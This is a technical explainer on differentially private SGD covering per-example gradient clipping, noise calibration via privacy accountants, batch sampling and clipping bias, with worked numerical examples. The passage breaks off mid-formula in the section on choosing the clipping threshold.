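# The privacy-utility trade-off in differentially private SGD: why stronger guarantees cost accuracy and make training runs differ

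## How differentially private SGD works

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive records while limiting how much the finished model can reveal about any one of them. It modifies ordinary training by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise. These changes usually make the model less accurate than one trained ordinarily on the same data, and they can cause two runs of the same private training to produce models that give different answers about the same person.

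DP-SGD was developed because trained models can reveal their training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. It introduces the algorithm now known as DP-SGD, which is designed to protect against an attacker who knows the whole training procedure, has the model's weights and may even control the rest of the training data. According to the survey *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), Song and colleagues introduced a private form of SGD for linear classifiers in 2013, and Bassily and colleagues sharpened its analysis a year later. Abadi and colleagues made it work for deep neural networks and found a much tighter way to calculate the total privacy loss over many steps. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still describes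 it as the state of the art in private training and lists Google and Meta among its users.

### Ordinary SGD

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label, and training is a search for weights that make the average loss small. For a single example, the gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Moving the weights the opposite way therefore lowers the loss. Computing gradients for the whole dataset before every move would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and takes a small step:

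new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this step thousands of times. The procedure doesn't limit the length of any one gradient, so an odd or mislabelled record can have a gradient many times longer than the others in its batch and can largely determine the direction of the update.

### The guarantee

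Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formulated differential privacy in 2006, with database queries in mind. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For any outcome of training, such as the model turning down a particular loan applicant, adding or removing one record can raise the probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small slack δ. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits decreases as well as increases. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness, since the data are fixed. A deterministic training procedure cannot meet the condition unless it ignores its data, because it would always produce one model from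 D and, in general, a different one from D′.

ε is easy to misread because the privacy guarantee depends on it exponentially. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so an outcome with a 1% probability without the record has at most a 1.11% probability with it (plus δ). At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72 and the limit is 2.72%. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so an outcome's probability could rise from 0.01% to nearly 30%, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues report that people who train deep networks still commonly accept any ε up to 10, while those who publish simple statistics usually stay below 1.

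The privacy budget ε is an upper bound on privacy loss, so a model with a large ε may still leak little in practice, as Papernot (2019) points out in a tutorial on the TensorFlow Privacy library. The pair (ε, δ) is also a coarse summary of the privacy guarantee. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that someone who knows only one such pair cannot rule out a highly accurate attack on a training record.

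The advice is to keep the slack δ well below 1/n for a dataset of n records. The definition permits a worst case in which each record has probability δ of triggering an output that exposes it outright, so δn records would be exposed on average. Papernot's tutorial trains on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with δ = 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, that gives an average of 0.6 exposures, which is hardly negligible. The Gaussian noise used in DP-SGD fails more gradually, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the ε bound breaks.

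The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. This is usually one training example, but a person may have supplied many. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a case where each person supplies at most 20 examples, so a guarantee of ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 per person. Some papers also define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. Two values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definitions of a record and of neighbours.

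### One step of DP-SGD

Differentially private SGD adds noise to the gradients during training. Abadi and colleagues chose this over adding noise to the final weights because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the weights of a deep network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Adding noise to the gradients is enough because differential privacy is invariant to post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without another look at the data, is equally private. If the gradients are private at each step, so are the resulting weights and every prediction computed from those weights.

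With N training examples, an intended batch size B, a clipping threshold C and a noise multiplier σ, one step runs as follows.

1. Draw a random batch, including each example independently with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is; a longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
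4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, once, with an independent draw for each weight, mean zero and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

DP-SGD becomes ordinary SGD when there is no noise (σ = 0) and no limit on gradient length (C infinite), as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes.

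We can work through differentially private SGD by hand for a model with two weights and a batch of three, using C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Third | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.2). The noise has standard deviation σC = 1 for each weight. If the two draws are −0.5 and 0.7, the noisy sum is (0.4, 0.9), the average is about (0.13, 0.30), and the two weights go down by 0.013 and 0.030. Ordinary SGD would have averaged the raw gradients to (1.1, 0.8) and lowered the weights by 0.11 and 0.08. With fresh draws of −1.2 and 0.4, the same private step gives a noisy sum of (−0.3, 0.6), and the first weight goes up instead of down.

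Batches are normally much larger than three. The algorithm adds noise once per batch, regardless of batch size, so with 3,000 examples the division in step 6 would shrink the noise's standard deviation to 1/3,000 per weight, while the average gradient would stay about as large as before. Clipping also introduces an error unrelated to the noise. In this example, the first gradient counted for ten times as much as the second before clipping and only twice as much afterwards, so the average no longer points in its true direction.

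### Why clipping comes before noise

The amount of noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest change that adding or removing one record can make to the result. A count of records has sensitivity 1. A sum of numbers that may take any value has infinite sensitivity, because the extra record could be arbitrarily large. Neural network gradients pose a similar problem because they have no bound that is easy to compute.

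In the example, removing the first record moves the raw sum from (3.3, 2.4) to (0.3, −1.6), a distance of 5, and a more unusual record could have moved it by 5,000. Removing the same record moves the clipped sum from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.3, −0.6), a distance of 1, and no record can move it further than C. Noise of standard deviation σC is therefore always σ times the largest possible shift, and the privacy analysis can rely on that ratio alone. Without clipping, one record could shift the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough. Clipping the noisy sum afterwards would not help, because a sum dominated by one record would still point in roughly the direction of that record's gradient.

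Engineers also often clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but Abadi and colleagues note that clipping the average is usually enough there. For privacy, clipping only the average is a poor way to limit one record's effect. If one did this in the example, clipping the average to length 1 and still dividing by three, removing the first record would move the result by about 1.33, compared with 0.33 when each gradient is clipped first. Larger batches widen the gap. Clipping every gradient limits one record's effect on the average to C/B, which shrinks as the batch grows, whereas a record with a huge gradient can move a clipped average by up to 2C in a batch of any size.

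Computing a separate gradient for each example is slow because standard software computes the batch's gradient in one go. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that a pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with SGD. Papernot describes a faster method that splits a batch of 256 into 32 groups of 8 and clips each group's average gradient, with some loss of model quality.

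### A complication in the division

Dividing the noisy gradient sum by a number fixed in advance is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. But the usual divisor is either the number of examples drawn or the expected number, N × q, and both depend on the data. Adding one record raises N by one, which makes the noise in the average very slightly narrower. Over many weights, these differences add up to a signal an attacker can detect.

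Wang and colleagues show that the standard analysis covers the noisy sum but not the division, and that the true guarantee for a single step weakens as the number of weights grows. In one of their calculations, an attacker who misses half of the cases in which the record was present raises a false alarm less than 20% of the time, while the standard analysis implies more than 40%. They also tested four published methods, three of them built on Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training, and measured more leakage than the stated guarantee allows in all four. They used small datasets, where one record changes N the most, because tests at realistic scale require too much computation. By their analysis, though, the variant in recent Opacus versions, which rounds the expected batch size down to a whole number, can fall well short of the stated guarantee on large datasets too. Many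 published values of ε rest on the analysis of the sum alone and are best read as nominal.

The analysis also assumes that each example enters a batch independently, but Abadi and colleagues write that in practice, practitioners shuffle the data and split it into equal groups for efficiency.

### What the trainer sets and what chance decides

Ordinary SGD requires a learning rate, a batch size and a number of steps T. DP-SGD adds a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ and a tolerated failure probability δ, which is used only in the privacy calculation. That calculation, called the privacy accountant, gives the total ε for the run from σ, δ, the sampling rate q and T. Most people fix ε and δ first and then solve for σ, as *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) describes. C does not affect ε because the noise grows in proportion to C, but it does affect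 how well the model learns. Trying several settings on the same private data and keeping the best model also reduces privacy, and a rigorous ε has to account for that loss.

Runs differ because the weights start from random values, each step draws a random batch, and each step adds random noise. Ordinary SGD already has the first two sources of randomness. The noise can't be made predictable to get repeatable results, because anyone who knew its exact values could subtract it and recover the clipped sum.

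Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, isolate this third source by holding the data and the starting weights fixed and measuring how the privacy noise alone changes individual predictions. They define disagreement for one input as 4p(1−p), where p is the share of repeated runs whose model predicts "yes". Disagreement is 0 if every run agrees, 0.36 if nine runs in ten predict "yes", and 1 at an even split, where the person's result is in effect a coin flip.

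### Scoring a model when one class is rare

A constant predictor is a model that gives the same output for every input. On data where 97% of the records are "no" and 3% are "yes", one that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time.

That 97% is the model's accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Recall is the share of one class's examples that the model gets right, here 100% for "no" and 0% for "yes". Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, here 50%. The *Metrics and scoring* guide for the Python library scikit-learn explains that balanced accuracy drops to one divided by the number of classes when a model beats chance only by exploiting the imbalance. A model that finds 60% of the "yes" records and gets 95% of the "no" records right has a balanced accuracy of 77.5% but a plain accuracy of just under 94%, so ranking by plain accuracy would put it below the constant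 predictor.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from a classifier's scores. Most classifiers give each input a score between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if it exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random or constant scores give an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can differ from the other measures. Suppose a model scores every "yes" record 0.3 and every "no" record 0.1. Its AUC is 1.0, but with a threshold of 0.5 it answers "no" to every record, so its accuracy, recalls and balanced accuracy are the same as those of a model that always answers "no". Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make every answer correct.

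## How the privacy budget sets the amount of noise

Practitioners choose σ for a given ε and δ using a privacy accountant, which adds up how much each step of DP-SGD leaks about the records in its batch. For most well-tuned private training, a short formula in the sampling rate q = B/N and the number of steps T closely approximates the σ that the accountant computes.

### Adding up the privacy loss

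Suppose an attacker sees one step's noisy sum and wants to know whether a certain record is in the training data. In the worst case, the record's clipped gradient has the full length C and the attacker can subtract everyone else's contribution. This leaves one informative number. In units of C, it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 if the record was in the batch or 0 if it was not. The privacy loss is the logarithm of a ratio: the number's probability density with the record in the data, divided by its density without the record. At a loss of 0 the attacker learns nothing, and a loss of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that the record is in the data.

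The privacy loss is random because the noise is random. For a record that is in every batch, the loss per step has mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Including the record in each batch only with probability q reduces both. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, prove that over very many steps, such a record leaks as much as one that is always present with its gradient scaled by q. The mean loss per step is therefore about q²/(2σ²) and the standard deviation about q/σ.

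Privacy losses from successive steps add up, a property called composition. The crudest bound on the total multiplies the worst-case ε of each step by the number of steps, T. This greatly overstates the total, because independent noise makes some steps reveal more than average and others less. The mean of the summed loss grows in proportion to T, but its standard deviation grows only with √T.

Take a dataset of 409,600 examples, a batch size of 4,096 (so q is 1%), 10,000 steps and σ = 3. One step has a mean loss of about 0.000006 and a standard deviation of 0.0033. The full run has a mean of 0.056 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The summed loss is close to normal, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations with probability less than δ, where log is the natural logarithm. This gives

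ε ≈ q²T/(2σ²) + (q/σ) × √(2T log(1/δ))

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, reach the same expression by another route. With δ = 10⁻⁷, the example run has ε ≈ 1.95. When ε is small compared with log(1/δ), the first term hardly matters, and solving for σ gives the scaling rule:

σ ≈ q × √(2T log(1/δ)) / ε

Halving ε doubles the noise σ, and so does quadrupling the number of steps. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises σ by only 41%.

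### Where the rule fails

Exact accountants numerically combine T copies of the true distribution of one step's loss and read off the ε that matches the chosen δ. They don't need to assume that the summed loss is normal. For the example run, they give an ε of roughly 1.7, so the formula slightly overestimates ε there. At large ε, the neglected first term starts to matter. In the ImageNet setting of Sander and colleagues, reducing ε from 8 to 1 takes a little over seven times the noise, while the scaling rule predicts eight times.

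The approximate formula for ε fails most seriously at low noise. Sander and colleagues varied σ and q together to hold the formula's ε constant, and compared it with the ε from a privacy accountant. The two agreed when σ was above about 2, but below that the accountant's ε rose steeply, and below 0.5 no meaningful guarantee was left. They call this the "privacy wall". It arises because the approximation treats each record as contributing slightly to every batch, when it actually contributes fully to a few. Heavy noise hides this difference, but with light noise a single batch containing the record can reveal that the record was used.

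A refined formula for the standard deviation of the total privacy loss replaces q√T/σ with q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). The refined value is 7% higher at σ = 2, 31% higher at σ = 1 and 3.7 times as high at σ = 0.5.

The wall also limits the benefit of sampling fewer examples. In *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, Lebeda, Regehr and Kamath (2024) calculated the smallest σ that meets a given guarantee at different sampling rates q. At high rates, σ falls roughly in proportion to q, as the rule predicts. At low rates, it falls much more slowly.

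### Noise against signal

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the batch size, so the noise in each weight's average gradient has standard deviation σC/B. With C = 1, this is the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is 0.00073 for σ = 3 and a batch of 4,096. The noise is independent across weights, so for d weights the noise vector's length is about √d times this standard deviation. For a model with one million weights, that is 1,000 × 0.00073, or about 0.73.

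The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, which it reaches only if every example's gradient has length 1 and points in the same direction. The gradients usually point in different directions, so their average is shorter. If its length is 0.1, the noise is seven times as long. With σ = 12, the noise has length 2.93, almost three times the average's maximum length.

Training can still succeed because the signal accumulates faster than the noise. If the average gradient keeps pointing the same way, the total signal grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while independent noise partly cancels and its total grows only with √T. With a steady signal of 0.1 per step, the total signal exceeds the total noise after about 54 steps at σ = 3 and about 860 steps at σ = 12. A real gradient changes direction as the weights move, so these numbers are underestimates.

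When steps are small, the noise can cancel out over many of them before the gradient has changed much. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, trained image classifiers with clipped gradients, with and without noise, at a high and a low learning rate. Noise badly damaged training at the high rate, but at the low rate the runs with and without noise progressed at similar speeds. The best learning rate for private training was about a tenth of the best rate without noise.

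A longer run does not improve the balance for free, because at a fixed ε more steps require a larger σ. Putting the scaling rule into the comparison gives

accumulated signal / accumulated noise ≈ s × N × ε / √(2d log(1/δ))

where s is the steady signal per step and C = 1. Neither T nor B appears. Within the range where the rule holds, the ratio depends on the amount of data, the privacy budget, the number of weights and how well the examples agree. Twice as much data allows half the ε at the same ratio. Ponomareva and colleagues accordingly suggest that practitioners should ask how much data and computation they need, more than whether differential privacy will work for their model.

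The number of weights predicts accuracy less reliably than the formula implies. Tramèr and Boneh found that linear models on handcrafted image features were more accurate than neural networks trained privately from raw pixels on two datasets where the linear models had more weights. They attribute the advantage to faster learning, since the linear models made more progress at low learning rates even without noise.

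### Why large batches help

Private training often uses batches of thousands of examples or more. For the dataset of 409,600 examples and the model with one million weights, the formula gives the same ε for the first three rows of this table.

| Batch size | Steps | Passes over the data | σ | ε | Noise length per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| 16,384 | 2,500 | 100 | 6 | 1.95 | 0.37 |
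| 16,384 | 10,000 | 400 | 12 | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 0.48 | 2.93 |

The last two rows have the same σ and very different noise, so σ alone says little about how hard training will be.

With the number of passes fixed, a batch four times as large doubles σ and halves the noise in each averaged gradient. This follows from the scaling rule, because the number of steps T is the number of passes divided by q, which makes q√T proportional to √q. Tramèr and Boneh found the same relation numerically, σ ≈ c√(B/N) for some constant c. The larger batch also leaves only a quarter as many steps, so each step has to be four times as large to move the weights as far. They show that the total noise added to the weights is then unchanged. When they trained networks on three image datasets at ε = 3, with batches of 512 to 4,096 and learning rates scaled in proportion, the training curves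 were nearly identical. Abadi and colleagues had found that a batch of about √N worked best, but they had held σ and the learning rate fixed while changing the batch size.

With the number of steps fixed, a larger batch means more passes over the data and more computation. In the limit of many steps, σ grows exactly in proportion to the batch, so the noise-batch ratio stays the same. The choice of examples in the batch also adds randomness to the average gradient, and Räisä and colleagues prove that this randomness always shrinks as the batch grows. Their calculations for finite runs show the noise-batch ratio falling too, most sharply as the sampling rate rises from very small values. They conclude that sampling saves computation but does not improve accuracy for a given budget.

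Reducing sampling randomness did not improve accuracy in experiments by Sander and colleagues, who varied the batch size while holding the noise-batch ratio and the number of steps fixed. As batches grew, accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and fell slightly on ImageNet. Random sampling often helps ordinary SGD find models that generalise better, which may explain the result. The main benefit of a large batch is then that it raises σ above the privacy wall. Their ImageNet reference run used σ = 2.5 with a batch of 16,384. The same noise-batch ratio with a batch of 128 means σ ≈ 0.02, which gives no meaningful privacy protection. They used such runs only to tune other settings with 1/128 of the compute, before one full-size private run.

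### Shuffled batches and Poisson accounting

All these calculations assume Poisson sampling, in which examples enter each batch independently. Most software instead shuffles the data once per epoch (one pass over the data) and cuts it into equal batches, because drawing random examples is slow when the data do not fit in memory and deep-learning software handles batches of varying size badly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that non-private training already uses shuffling, so engineers can add privacy to an existing pipeline. Many engineers who shuffle still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

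*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the privacy guarantees of Poisson sampling and shuffling can differ substantially, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result from one epoch to many. One cause is that Poisson sampling can leave a record out of an entire epoch. The probability of this is about 37% when the epoch has many steps and the sampling probability q is one divided by the number of steps. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per epoch, so an attacker knows that the record's gradient is in one of the batches.

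Fixed-size batches can also directly increase the noise required. If a batch must contain exactly B examples, adding a record removes another, so the clipped sum can change by 2C instead of C. Lebeda and colleagues show that drawing a new fixed-size batch without replacement at each step requires exactly twice the σ of Poisson sampling. At high sampling rates, the noise that gives ε = 10 with fixed-size batches would give about ε = 5 with Poisson sampling. At low rates, it would give an ε below 1, and a trainer who ignores the difference could report that value for a run whose guarantee is ε = 10.

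One remedy is to use Poisson sampling, which the privacy accounting is based on. Chua and colleagues implemented it for large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Others have designed schemes that assign each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. These are nearly as convenient as shuffling and permit accounting close to the Poisson case.

### A lower bound on the noise

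The scaling rule tells a trainer how much noise is enough. Ertan and van Dijk, in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, ask how little noise could ever be enough. They consider one epoch of shuffled training with M steps and prove that at least one of two things must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

The separation κ measures how far the mechanism is from perfect privacy. An attacker who tries to tell whether a record was used can raise false alarms or miss true cases. Under perfect privacy, the rates of these two errors add up to at least 1, as with blind guessing. With separation κ, the best attacker can bring the sum down to 1 − √2·κ. At the largest possible κ, about 0.71, the attacker makes no errors.

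| Steps in the epoch (M) | σ must be at least | or κ is at least | Sum of the attacker's error rates is then at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.316 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.327 | 0.54 |

A thousandfold increase in steps lowers the noise threshold by less than a third.

The proof uses a simple attack, and the best possible attack does at least as well. After subtracting everyone else's gradients, the attacker has M numbers. These are all noise if the record was absent, but if it was present, one of them is shifted up by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The attacker looks only at the largest number. The largest of M standard normal draws is typically close to √(2 ln M), so a shift bigger than that tends to stand out.

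The theorem assumes that the record's gradient reaches the clipping threshold and that the attacker sees every update and knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in each batch. For Poisson sampling, the noise threshold is the same, but the bound on κ is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, which lowers it to about 0.20 in both rows.

Staying above the threshold is far from enough for privacy. Ertan and van Dijk applied an accountant for shuffled batches at exactly the threshold, where σ is 0.29 for 50,000 training images and a batch of 128. They found that ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25, and it was above 11 in every configuration they tried. Reaching a single-digit ε in such settings therefore takes more noise than the theorem requires, and the accountant determines how much is needed. Their experiments at the threshold also found substantial losses of accuracy, but the loss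 from a given σ depends on the batch size and the number of weights, and the bound fixes neither.

Some argue that the standard analysis assumes too strong an attacker, one who sees every intermediate update. Many organisations release only the final model, and "hidden-state" analyses try to prove stronger guarantees for them by assuming that the intermediate updates stay secret. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that after a short initial period, further steps leak nothing more if the loss is smooth and convex and the domain is bounded. Neural networks do not have such losses. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the full sequence of updates, so no hidden-state analysis can improve the guarantee for every loss. The final weights of an ordinary network may still leak less, but a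 proof would have to use some property that ordinary networks have and the constructed loss lacks.

Hiding the updates does not always reduce the noise required in practice, even for convex problems. Tramèr and Boneh found that, over ten epochs with batches of 512 from 50,000 examples, an early hidden-state method needed more noise than the standard analysis for every ε between about 0.2 and 40.

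Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the standard attacker model, not to DP-SGD itself. They suggest privacy definitions that protect typical datasets with high probability instead of every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. But they also note that the threshold of 1/√(2 ln M) comes from what the attacker observes, not from how privacy is measured. Replacing ε with another measure would leave the attack just as effective. The attack would fail if the attacker could not see each update or could not subtract the other gradients.

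## What gradient clipping does to the learning signal

Clipping shortens long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged, which can tilt the average gradient in the same direction at every step. This systematic error is called clipping bias. Unlike the noise in DP-SGD, which has mean zero and partly cancels over many steps, clipping bias does not cancel, so training settles on the wrong solution however long it runs.

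### A worked example

Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 0 and 9, and a model with a single weight w has to learn their mean, which is 3. The loss for a record with value a is (w − a)²/2, so its gradient is w − a. At w = 3 the three gradients are 3, 3 and −6, which sum to zero, so ordinary gradient descent stops there.

With C = 1, the gradients at w = 3 become 1, 1 and −1. Their sum is 1, so training lowers w. Once w is below 1, the two records with value 0 each contribute w, while the record with value 9 still contributes −1. Training settles at w = 0.5, where these contributions cancel.

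For any C up to 6, the same calculation gives a resting point of C/2. At C = 6 clipping no longer shortens any gradient at w = 3, so the bias is gone. But the noise has standard deviation σC, so it is six times as large as at C = 1.

A very small clipping threshold C moves the answer towards 0, the median of the data. When clipping cuts every gradient to the same length, only each gradient's sign matters. Training then solves a different problem and moves towards the point with equally many records on either side.

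The best threshold C depends on the amount of noise. As long as the gradient from the 9 is longer than C, the random spread in the final w is kC, where k depends on σ, the learning rate and the batch size. The typical error is roughly √((3 − C/2)² + (kC)²), which is smallest at C = 6/(1 + 4k²).

| C | w settles near | Bias | Typical error if k = 0.1 | Typical error if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
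| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

With little noise, the best clipping threshold C is close to 6. With k = 0.5, the best C is 3, because halving the noise is worth a bias of 1.5. Stronger privacy raises σ and therefore k, so it favours a smaller C and more bias.

### Bias against noise in general

Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, give explicit formulas for both errors. They state them for clipped losses, which their method uses to set the learning rate privately. If L is the loss of one example and B is the batch size, then

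bias = (1/B) × sum of (L − C) over the examples with L > C

noise variance = (σC/B)²

Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias, which reaches zero once C exceeds the largest loss, but the noise variance grows with the square of C. A larger batch reduces the noise but not the bias. As the batch grows, the bias approaches the share of examples with losses above C times the average amount by which they exceed it. If 10% of the losses exceed C by an average of 2, the bias is 0.2 at any large batch size.

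Gradients have many entries, and each one receives noise. For a model with one million weights, the noise vector added to the gradient is over 1,200 times as long as the average size of the noise added to a loss with the same σ, C and B. Bu and Liu therefore clip losses at roughly their typical size, which nearly removes the bias, but scale gradients down to a very small length.

Gradients also have directions, so the parts that clipping removes from them can cancel, whereas the amounts it removes from losses are all positive and add up. In the example, at w = 3 and C = 1, clipping removes 2 from the gradient of each of the two zeros and −5 from the gradient of the 9. These removed parts have a total length of 9 but sum to −1.

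A small clipping threshold C also limits the randomness that comes from sampling examples. This matters when gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. Chuan He (2025), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods*, analysed non-private training that clips each gradient entry separately and derived a bound on the variance that grows as C^(2−α), where α lies between 0 and 2 and is smaller for heavier tails. The bias shrinks as C rises if the two tails are nearly symmetric. Private training adds noise whose variance grows as C² regardless of the data.

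### When the errors cancel

DP-SGD often works with thresholds so small that clipping shortens most gradients. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) explains this by symmetry. Each example's gradient is the true average gradient plus a deviation. If every deviation is as likely as its exact opposite, the gradients come in pairs, one on each side of the true gradient. The average of a clipped pair never points against the true gradient, so training still reduces the loss.

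Let p be the probability that a deviation is shorter than C/4. Chen and colleagues prove that the average clipped gradient extends in the true gradient's direction by at least p times the true gradient's length or p × ¾C, whichever is smaller. The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the weights move. Under these conditions, clipping slows DP-SGD's convergence by only a constant factor.

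The factor p can be zero. Suppose the records are −3 and 3, and C = 1. The correct answer is 0, but at every w between −2 and 2 the two gradients have opposite signs and lengths of at least 1, so the clipped gradients cancel exactly. The deviations are symmetric, but all of them have length 3, so p = 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee any progress. In private training, the noise would still move the weight at random within this range. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) call such a range a "lazy region" in *Automatic Clipping* and show one in logistic regression, where the gradients of two classes cancel.

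Clipping bias can be harmless even without exact symmetry. If most examples are already well classified, for instance, their gradients may scatter evenly around zero and cancel, while the rest scatter evenly around a useful direction. The bias is harmful when the deviations are skewed against the true gradient, or when a large group and a small group of examples have gradients that point in different directions, as in the example with 0, 0 and 9. Rare classes can create the same pattern.

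Chen and colleagues examined whether real gradients are symmetric by training small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and σ = 1.1. They projected the gradients of individual examples onto random planes and plotted them. The plots were lopsided at first and became more symmetric during training. This is encouraging, but it covers two small networks, and nobody can certify symmetry across all the dimensions of a gradient. They also cite earlier work in which recurrent language models did best with a threshold of about 10, and suggest that gradients in such models may be less symmetric.

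One remedy for lopsided gradients is to add Gaussian noise to each gradient before clipping it. This makes the distribution more symmetric, and the bound on the bias falls with the square of the noise's scale. In tests on simple problems like the one above, the modified version reached the right answers where standard DP-SGD settled at wrong ones. The extra noise provides no privacy guarantee of its own and can slow training.

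### A bias that no step size removes

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, do without the symmetry assumption. They assume a mild form of smoothness and that the deviations of individual gradients have a root-mean-square length of at most s. Under these conditions, clipped SGD reduces the length of the true gradient to the order of

min(s, s²/C)

and in the worst case no further. Smaller steps and longer training shrink the other terms in their bound but not this one. The same holds for DP-SGD, where larger batches reduce the sampling noise and leave the bias unchanged.

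They prove that no better general guarantee is possible. For any threshold C up to 2s, they construct a loss for which the true gradient has length at least s/12 wherever clipped training can settle. As in the example of 0, 0 and 9, a minority of the records, about 7%, have one value, and the rest have another 4s away. For larger thresholds, the gradient's length is at least s²/(6C).

These are worst cases, and the bias can be smaller on particular datasets. For 0, 0 and 9, s is about 4.2, so the formula gives 4.2 at C = 1 and 3 at C = 6, but the true gradient at the resting point is 2.5 at C = 1 and zero at C = 6. The bias disappears at C = 6 because no deviation is longer than 6. Many earlier analyses assume that deviations have a maximum length and set C above it. But a single outlier can make that maximum very large, and the noise would have to grow with it.

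The results of Koloskova and colleagues are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because Koloskova's describe the worst distribution with a given spread, while Chen's describe distributions that are close to symmetric. Someone training a model usually cannot tell in advance which description fits it better.

The bias arises because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately. Clipping only the exact average gradient of the whole dataset preserves its direction, and training still reaches the right answer, though more slowly. When Koloskova and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on one example at a time, lowering the learning rate brought unclipped SGD closer to the optimum but did not help clipped SGD.

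In theory, raising the clipping threshold C during training removes the bias. Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, note that earlier guarantees for individual runs, as opposed to averages over runs, typically rely on a threshold that increases with the number of steps T, which would also increase the privacy noise. They prove a guarantee that holds for a fixed C and allows heavy-tailed gradients. Training approaches a neighbourhood of the best solution at a rate of about 1/√T. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the clipping bias and the privacy noise, which the trainer can balance by choosing C.

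### Choosing C and the learning rate together

Lowering C at a fixed σ leaves ε unchanged, because the noise shrinks in proportion. What does change is the size of the signal relative to the noise. When C is longer than most gradients, lowering it reduces the noise and leaves most of the signal intact. Once C is shorter than every gradient, the signal and the noise shrink together, and their ratio stops improving. Each update is then

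η × C × (sum of gradients scaled to length 1 + σ × standard Gaussian noise) / B

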